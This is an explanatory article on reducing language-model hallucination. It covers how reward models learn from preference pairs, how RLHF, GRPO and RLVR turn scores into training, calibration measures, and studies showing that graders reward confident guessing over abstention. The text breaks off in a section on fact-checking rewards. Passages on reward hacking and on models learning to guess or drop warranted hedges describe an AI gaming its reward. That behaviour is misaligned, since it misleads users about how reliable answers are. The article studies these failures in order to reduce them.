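# Reducing hallucination and improving reward models through alignment training, source attribution and uncertainty estimation

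## Hallucination, reward models and the three remedies

A language model answers a question by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one, and repeating until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. In a second phase, called alignment training, they train it further on examples, human preferences or rewards so that it behaves as they intend. Neither phase guarantees accuracy, and a model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. A plausible statement that is false, or that the model's sources do not support, is called a hallucination.

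Alignment training often uses a second model, called a reward model, to score the quality of answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores confident errors above correct but hesitant answers, training will make confident errors more common. Reducing hallucination therefore requires examining both the reward model and the model being trained.

### Wrong about the text, wrong about the world

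Suppose a document says Google was founded in 2001, and a model asked about the document answers 1998. As *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out, the answer is factually correct but contradicts the document. Researchers call agreement with the given text faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality.

An older pair of terms classifies hallucinations by their relation to the input. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, while an extrinsic one adds something that the input can neither support nor refute. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. It would be an intrinsic hallucination to write in a summary that the agency rejected the vaccine, and an extrinsic one to add that China began testing a COVID-19 vaccine.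 The added claim may well be true, but the article contains no evidence either way.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, defines hallucination as output that departs from the input or the training data, and treats errors about the world as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023. If it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host at the end of 2024, the answer is false but not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If the model describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop in detail, it has hallucinated. The two errors need different remedies. The model can avoid the bookshop error by declining to answer (abstention), but it needs newer information to correct the Olympics error. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced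 models have trained on it.

The broad opening definition also counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, since it misleads the reader either way. But under a definition this broad, two studies can both report a "hallucination rate" and measure different things, so every such figure needs a statement of what it was measured against.

Citations and stated confidence add more ways for an answer to be right or wrong. Attribution links a claim to the source that supports it. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that passage when it made the claim. Each row below puts the same made-up example answer in different circumstances: "The Alder Street bridge opened in 1932, according to the town's website. I am 95% sure."

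| Circumstances | True? | Citation correct? | Citation faithful? | Overconfident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1932. The page gives 1932, and the model took the date from it. Answers like this are right 95% of the time. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, but the model had the date from training and attached the page afterwards. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Opened in 1932. The page gives 1932, and the model took the date from it. Answers like this are right 60% of the time. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
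| Opened in 1932. The page mentions the bridge but no date. Answers like this are right 60% of the time. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Opened in 1934. The page gives 1932 by mistake, and the model took the date from it. Answers like this are right 95% of the time. | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A reader who clicks the link can catch the missing date in the fourth row, but can't tell the first row from the second by the text alone. A single answer can't show overconfidence either, because measuring it requires checking many answers to see how often the model is right when it gives 95% confidence.

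### How a reward model learns from pairs

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, and reward models usually learn from such comparisons. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of model answers. Asked about the South African president, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious, but the label does not record which of these qualities led to the preference.

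To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small component that returns one number, r. They fit that number with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of both. With strength written as e raised to the power r, this becomes:

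P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give about 73%, so a score of 3 has no meaning as a grade by itself.

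Training minimizes the loss −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one. It is 1.31 when the preferred answer scores one point lower, which produces a stronger correction. The formula has no term for truth, so the reward model learns about accuracy only to the extent that the people comparing the answers noticed and valued it.

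### From a score to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, calls the system in training the policy. Here the policy is the language model and an action is a whole answer. The usual objective is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is a prompt and y an answer that the policy draws. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. The factor β sets the price of drifting.

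Liu and colleagues give the exact solution of this objective, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference gives a wrong answer 90% probability and the right answer 10%, and the reward model scores the right one a point higher. The right answer then rises to 23% with β = 1, or to 86% with β = 0.25. But if the reward model errs and scores the wrong answer a point higher, that answer rises from 90% to 96%, or to 99.8% at the lower β. The KL penalty restrains the policy in the same way whether or not the reward is correct.

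Developers accept that drawback because optimization pushes the policy toward answers the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the training pairs. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. The familiar symptom is long-winded or repetitive answers that score well but read badly.

Some methods skip part of this process. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers from it and returns the one with the highest score.

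For the reinforcement learning itself, many recent studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An update needs to know how much better an answer was than expected, a quantity called the advantage. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a further model to predict the expected reward. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

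advantage of answer i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The update makes the successful answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. One variant omits the division, which would make the advantages here +0.75 and −0.25.

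When the whole answer gets a single reward, every token in it receives the same advantage. If one false sentence gives a ten-sentence answer a low score, the update also makes the nine true sentences less likely.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the policy and the algorithm but replaces the reward model with a verifier, which is a program or model that checks the answer against a reference answer or retrieved documents. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the policy has an incentive to guess.

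RLVR suits mathematics and code, where software can check whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues observe that its signal is less noisy than human preference, but correct answers to hard questions may be so rare that the policy seldom receives a reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) extend the method to open-ended text in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* by using a language model as the verifier. The verifier compares the answer with retrieved web documents and returns 1 only if it finds no contradiction.

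Developers often combine the methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, starts with about a million instruction examples, continues with about a million preference pairs, and finishes with RLVR on about ten thousand prompts.

### Calibration, on ten answers

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. The table shows ten hypothetical answers. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

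| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 40% | Right | 0.36 |
| 7 | 40% | Right | 0.36 |
| 8 | 40% | Wrong | 0.16 |
| 9 | 40% | Wrong | 0.16 |
| 10 | 40% | Wrong | 0.16 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets three right, a gap of 0.30, then gives five at 40% and gets two right, a gap of 0. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Damani and colleagues use ten groups. A real measurement needs far more than ten answers, because with only five in a group, one lucky guess would shift the group's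 accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.285. Lower is better for both measures, but they measure different things. If the model had given 50% confidence every time, its ECE would be a perfect 0, because it was right on half the questions, but its confidence would not help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Its Brier score would be 0.25. If it had given 60% for the first five questions and 40% for the rest, its ECE would again be 0, but its Brier score would fall slightly, to 0.24, because its confidence would distinguish the more accurate group from the less accurate one. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model's expected score is best when its confidence equals the true probability.

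A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.60, and it would stay at 0.60 if the model replaced every 90% with 60%.

Miscalibration causes harm when someone acts on a model's stated confidence. Suppose a user sets a confidence target of 80%, asking the model to abstain whenever it is less sure than that. The model answers the first five questions and abstains on the rest, but only three of the five answers are correct, so the user gets 60% accuracy instead of 80%.

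### Two kinds of doubt

All of this concerns the policy's uncertainty about its answer, such as how likely it is that the bridge opened in 1932. A reward model can also be uncertain about whether its score for the answer is correct. The literature calls both "uncertainty", but a method that measures one may give no information about the other.

The 73% in the Bradley-Terry example means that people should prefer A in about 73 of a hundred comparisons like this one. It does not measure how uncertain the reward model is about that prediction. The other 27 may reflect real differences of taste, which more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from too little data or knowledge, and more of either could remove it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, represents it as an interval around each score. One common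 way to obtain the interval is to train several scoring components on the same pairs and measure how much they disagree.

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, each give or take 0.8, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.6, and the probability that people prefer A could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The scores alone give a single figure of 73%, which doesn't show that the model may have ranked the two in the wrong order.

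Either model can easily be uncertain when the other is confident. The policy may be unsure of the bridge's date while the reward model, trained on thousands of comparisons between similar answers, scores its reply within a narrow interval. Or the policy may assign 95% confidence to an answer about maritime law, a field in which the reward model has seen no comparisons. ECE measures how well the policy's confidence matches whether its answers are correct, and how well the reward model's confidence matches whether people chose the answers it predicted they would. A reward model can therefore have an ECE of zero and still favor false answers if people preferred them.

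### Where the remedies enter

In each iteration of the training loop, the policy samples answers to a prompt, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy.

Alignment training for accuracy changes the scoring so that supported claims, honest expressions of confidence and appropriate abstention score higher than a fluent guess. The training update then uses these scores to adjust the policy.

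Source attribution ties each claim to a document that someone can check. The policy has to supply the citation when it writes, and the reward model or verifier can read the retrieved evidence before it scores the answer.

Uncertainty estimation applies to both the policy's answers and the reward model's scores. The policy can express uncertainty by stating its confidence in an answer or by abstaining. Training can use the reward model's uncertainty to discount rewards based on too little data before updating the policy.

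## Finding out what the current reward teaches

A developer who wants fewer hallucinations should first find out which answers the existing reward favors. If the reward encourages guessing, a larger model or better data may not stop the guessing. But some errors come from pretraining, before any reward applies, and need a different fix.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that the model didn't learn the date in pretraining, and that developers' later tests and training reward it for giving one anyway.

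### Errors that clean data leave behind

Suppose the pretraining text contains no false statements at all. Kalai and colleagues show that a model fitted to it will still make errors, by comparing writing with an easier task: judging whether a given statement is valid. Their imaginary test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of plausible false ones chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it assigns the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. With V as the number of valid ones, they prove that

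rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors on the test − V/E − δ

For a question about one person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, is a coarse measure of miscalibration. It compares the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/E threshold with the share of the training text that does. If the two shares differ, the model could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities, so pretraining normally pushes δ toward zero. When δ is near zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will write errors at least 19% of the time.

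Models misjudge fewer statements when the facts follow a pattern. They rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can learn each one only by seeing it in training. Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting errors with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to approximate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

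The exact theorem subtracts corrections, which are large for small datasets. Before δ is subtracted, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 20% to about 8% with a million training examples, and to about 18% with a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and that there is only one way to write each of them.

Missing facts are only one source of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although its training data surely cover spelling. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, since DeepSeek-V3 processes text in multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out and correctly counts one D. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which models can repeat.

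*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model. Its first proof lists all models and all inputs, then defines the true answer to each input as something other than the output of the model at the same position in the list, so every model is wrong on at least one input. Another proof concerns the question of whether a given program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can answer in every case.

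Kalai and colleagues reply to this kind of argument with the counterexample of a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It is nearly useless, but it never states a falsehood. The two positions conflict only if an abstention counts as a hallucination. In the proof about programs, the model may output only yes or no, so it cannot abstain. The impossibility results therefore show that no model can answer every question correctly, which is a reason to let models decline to answer.

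### What a 20% guess is worth

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly, and the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

- A guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.
- "I don't know" scores 0.

Over a hundred such questions, the model that guesses scores about 20 points and makes 80 false statements, while the model that abstains scores zero and makes none. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. If each wrong answer lost one point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would have an expected score of −0.6, and abstaining would score higher.

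The same arithmetic applies in training when the grade is the reward, as in RLVR. Suppose GRPO samples five answers to the question and gets one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2 and every other answer gets −0.5. The update therefore penalizes the honest "I don't know" as much as each wrong guess.

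Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks grade answers, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination benchmarks will not be enough while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

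### What the incentive argument leaves open

The calculation proves that guessing raises the expected score under 1/0 grading. Neither the calculation nor the survey of benchmarks shows how much of a particular model's hallucination comes from that incentive, because nobody in the study trained the same model under two grading rules. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the argument, but alignment training changed many things about GPT-4 at once. Damani and colleagues came closer to a direct test by measuring calibration before and after training on right-or-wrong rewards.

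The theory also simplifies what an error is. It counts a biography with one wrong date the same as a wholly invented one, and it doesn't account for misunderstandings of ambiguous questions. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a right-or-wrong grader still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Just before each model wrote its first token, they subtracted its highest score for any token that begins an abstention from its highest score for any token that begins an answer. A positive difference favors answering, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

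This difference was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had usable information about whether they could answer. Yet they leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. The components that favor abstaining act in later layers than those that favor answering, and are often too weak to reverse the result.

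A small classifier trained on those components improved the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points. That suggests some hallucinations happen because the model fails to use a signal it already has. But all ten models had already had instruction training, so the study can't show whether a reward for guessing weakened the late components or they were already weak after pretraining.

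### How reward models scored hedged answers

For open-ended questions, the score usually comes from a reward model, which developers can query directly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) queried a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They paired questions about the capitals of various countries with 30 common reply openings. On average, plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" −1.86.

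If the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these averages, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording corresponds to a preference of over 99% for the plain wording, and the gap between emphatic and hedged wording corresponds to a preference of about 94% for the emphatic wording. A policy trained on such scores would learn to drop its hedges, even when they were warranted.

Plain wording isn't neutral for readers either. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginning of an AI system's reply. The participants relied on plain openings 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones under 10%. They took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, so rewarding plain statements in effect rewards sounding sure.

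To find the source of the bias, Zhou and colleagues examined four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Emphatic wording was slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), although they had expected people to favor it. Hedges were also more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). In direct comparisons, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters disliked expressions of doubt and did not particularly favor emphasis.

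These differences are small compared with the gaps in the reward scores, and the comparison does not control for accuracy. Writers may hedge more when their answers are worse. If so, raters could have rejected some of those answers for good reasons, and the reward model would have learned to penalize the hedging that accompanied the poor answers.

### Identical answers with different confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed that ambiguity in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by keeping the answer fixed. They took answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of the answers. An instruction at the start explained the scale. They chose high scores at random from the whole numbers 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

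When two answers differed only in this number, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher number. This held for both the better and the worse answers in RewardBench. When Leng and colleagues attached low confidence to the better answer and high confidence to the worse one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than in the original pairs. The main tests used ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy trained by DPO whose probabilities can serve as a reward.

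The first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on preference pairs in which each answer appears twice, once with high stated confidence and once with low. The model learns to score the preferred answer higher when its stated confidence is high, and the rejected answer higher when it is low. Nobody has to label which answers are true, which saves work, but the reward model therefore learns to match confidence to people's preferences, including their mistakes.

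The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during training. It strips the confidence line from the answer, obtains a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 3 receives 3.8 if the policy stated 90% confidence, but only 2.4 if it stated 20%. An answer that scores 1 receives 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.6 at 20%. But because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, the policy gets the most reward by stating either 0% or 100%, so it has no incentive to report 70% when it is 70% sure.

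Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with both methods and with ordinary PPO. These are some of the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Dataset | Measure | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | ECE | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| | Accuracy | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| SciQ (science questions) | ECE | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
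| | AUROC | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | Accuracy | 91.1% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | ECE | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| | Accuracy | 46.5% | 47.0% | 44.6% |

Calibration error fell on all three datasets, and accuracy changed little. But AUROC, which measures how often right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, stayed close to the chance level of 0.5 and dropped on SciQ. Much of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from lower confidence overall. Calibration error on TruthfulQA also remained large, at 0.35 even with PPO-C.

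Zhou's and Leng's results describe reward models available by 2024. These results are a good reason to test a newer reward model, but they can't show how it will score.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them with right-or-wrong rewards. If such rewards encourage guessing, these models might hallucinate more than comparable models without the training. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared several pairs of models, one with the training and one without, on three benchmarks. For TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, a language model judged whether each answer was truthful. For HaluEval-QA, the tested model had to choose which of two answers was factually correct. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks, and the reasoning model comes second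 in each pair.

| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The first three pairs support the suspicion, but in the last pair, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. Reasoning training therefore does not have to increase hallucination.

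The two small distilled models show the largest drops, but they are weak evidence about rewards because their developers trained them on 800,000 examples written with DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. Their HaluEval-QA scores are also suspiciously low. Random choice between two answers would score 50%, so a score of 11.6% suggests a cause other than ignorance, perhaps replies in a format the scoring program could not read.

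The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and attributed most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer can't identify those steps. However, R1 was the model that counted the letters in "DEEPSEEK" correctly, so the same training may help with questions a model can work out but hurt with those it has to answer from memory.

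Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation. If only one answer in a hundred earns a reward, most samples in the simplest form of reinforcement learning produce no update, and the rare success produces a large one. This makes training unstable, and the policy has to keep trying varied answers to find any reward. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. This explains why right-or-wrong rewards can fail to remove a confident error, but not why a model would make more errors after training than before. The o1 results suggest that other parts of the training matter too. Li and Ng's remedy is to reward factual accuracy at each reasoning step.

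### A test with matched answers

A developer can combine Zhou's and Leng's methods to test any reward model before training with it. The developer first collects about 200 questions with known answers and finds a plausible wrong answer to each. For questions about capital cities, Zhou and colleagues used the country's largest city that is not the capital. The developer then writes both answers in several ways, changing only one thing at a time, and has the reward model score every version.

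The scores below are invented. The question is the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila, and the wrong answer is Luganville.

| Wording | Port Vila (true) | Luganville (false) |
|---|---|---|
| "It's …" | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| "I'm certain it's …" | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's …" | 0.9 | 0.2 |

"I don't know" scores −0.5.

This reward model does distinguish true answers from false ones, scoring the plain true answer 1.2 points above the plain false one. But hedging lowers the score by 2.1 points when the answer is true and by 1.6 when it is false. The plain false answer therefore scores 0.9 points above the hedged true one, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 71% preference for the false answer.

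The table also shows what a policy would learn to do when unsure. With a 20% chance of being right, a plain answer has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.04, compared with 0.34 for a hedged answer and −0.5 for an abstention, so the policy would learn to state its guess as fact. If the plain false answer scored −2.0 instead of 1.8, the plain guess would have an expected reward of −1.0, and the hedged answer would have the highest. With the same change, a plain answer with a 90% chance of being right would still have a higher expected reward than a hedged one, at 2.5 against 0.83. The first scores to compare are therefore those of the two false answers, because hedging will never have the higher expected reward as long as the reward model scores the plain false answer above the hedged one.

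Testing how the reward model scores stated confidence needs a separate run, in which "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" is added to the true and false answers, with an instruction that explains the scale. High confidence should raise the score of the true answer and lower that of the false one. If it raises both by about the same amount, the reward model has the bias that Leng and colleagues found.

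A few precautions make the results easier to trust:

- Use many phrasings of each kind, because a reward model may react to one particular expression.
- Include a neutral phrase as long as the hedge ("The answer to this is …"), since the reward model may be responding to length.
- Count how often each version wins as well as averaging the scores, so that a few extreme questions don't decide the result.

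The test also works on a verifier. A verifier that checks only for the correct name would give all three true answers the same score, so hedging would not lower it.

If the plain true and plain false answers score about the same, the reward model has a different fault. It can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and changing how it scores hedges won't fix that. The model will need evidence to check the answers against.

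## Rewarding claims that sources bear out

One way to bring evidence into training is to have a separate program check each answer against documents, then calculate the reward from the result. The policy answers from memory, without seeing the documents or writing citations. The next section covers methods that add citations.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026, first posted in August 2025), rewards an answer for the share of its claims that web pages support. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, published in October 2025 by another team, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives a reward of 1 unless the documents contradict the answer.

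### Splitting an answer and checking the pieces

The developer first needs questions that call for facts. The Meta researchers asked a language model to find some in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, but many of its picks were poor, so they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions instead. They gave it example prompts from WildChat, for realism, and from LongFact, a benchmark whose questions take several paragraphs of facts to answer. The Washington team used GPT-4.1 to select WildChat conversations whose answers contained checkable facts.

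The next step is to split each answer into claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how this technique developed. FActScore, from 2023, breaks a biography into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. VeriScore, from 2024, also handles other kinds of text. It extracts only verifiable claims, uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them, and checks them against web search results.

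*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows with an example why judging whether a source supports a claim is harder than it looks. A model's answer makes seven claims about Alan Turing: that he was born in 1911, died in 1954, died in New York, and was American, a computer scientist, a logician and the father of artificial intelligence. The reference text's first sentence gives his dates as 1912 to 1954 and calls him an English mathematician, computer scientist and cryptanalyst. Its second sentence says that he is widely considered the father of theoretical computer science and artificial intelligence.

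| Claim | Reference text | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1911 | Contradicts it | No |
| Died in 1954 | Supports it | Yes |
| Died in New York | Doesn't mention it | No |
| American | Contradicts it | No |
| Computer scientist | Supports it | Yes |
| Logician | Doesn't mention it | Yes |
| Father of artificial intelligence | Supports it | Yes, by reputation |

The reference supports three of the seven claims, so the answer's factual precision is 43%. A verifier that looks only for contradictions finds two errors and passes the other five claims, including the false claim that Turing died in New York (he died in Wilmslow, England). But counting only supported claims penalizes the true statement that he was a logician, and a better search would settle both claims.

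Searching is slow, however. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes to check one answer, and reinforcement learning has to score thousands. Chen and colleagues at Meta cut the time to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel, using eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 GPUs. For the final evaluation they used the original VeriScore with its own models, so that the policy's score would depend less on quirks of the checker used in training.

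Chen and colleagues at Washington collected the documents in advance. For each prompt, they searched Google using the answer already in the dataset, saved up to ten pages, and dropped the prompt if they found fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer in one pass, without splitting it into claims. This is two to four times as fast as using VeriScore. But the saved pages were found using the dataset's answer. If the policy makes a claim about something that answer didn't mention, the pages may not cover it, in which case the claim will pass.

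### Training on the most accurate samples

In earlier, offline methods, the developer scores a batch of answers once and then trains on that fixed batch. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to each question, and the developer fine-tunes it on the one with the highest precision. Another version pairs a more precise answer with a less precise one and trains on the pair with DPO. FLAME, a method from 2024, ranks answers to factual questions by precision and answers to other requests by how well they follow instructions.

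Both versions tend to shorten answers. Getting one fact right is much easier than getting fifty right, so the most precise sample is often one that states few facts. When Wen and colleagues tested offline fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the average biography went from 17.6 correct facts to 5.7 and from 12.5 wrong ones to 4.0. Accuracy rose from 49% to 54%, but the average biography lost more correct facts than wrong ones.

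The Meta team tried to prevent this by pairing only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. With these pairs, DPO raised average precision from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. But with GPT-4o as the judge, the new answers won only 37.8% of comparisons with the answers the model gave before DPO. Amatya and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they rebuilt FLAME. Their version was more accurate on biographies than the published one, but its win rate against ordinary alignment training was 37.7%, below the published 51.2%.

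Offline samples also go out of date, because they come from the model as it was before training. This may be partly why DPO helped the Washington team less, lowering their Qwen3-8B model's hallucination rate from 61.9% to 53.4%.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Online reinforcement learning scores new answers from the policy as it changes. The Meta reward for each answer is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

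where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. W is 1 if the answer beats a reference answer and 0 otherwise. To decide, the original model writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two is better. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, respectively. Suppose one answer has five claims, all supported, and another has fifty, of which forty are supported. Without the relevance term, they score as follows.

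| Weight on detail | 5 of 5 supported | 40 of 50 supported |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.16 |

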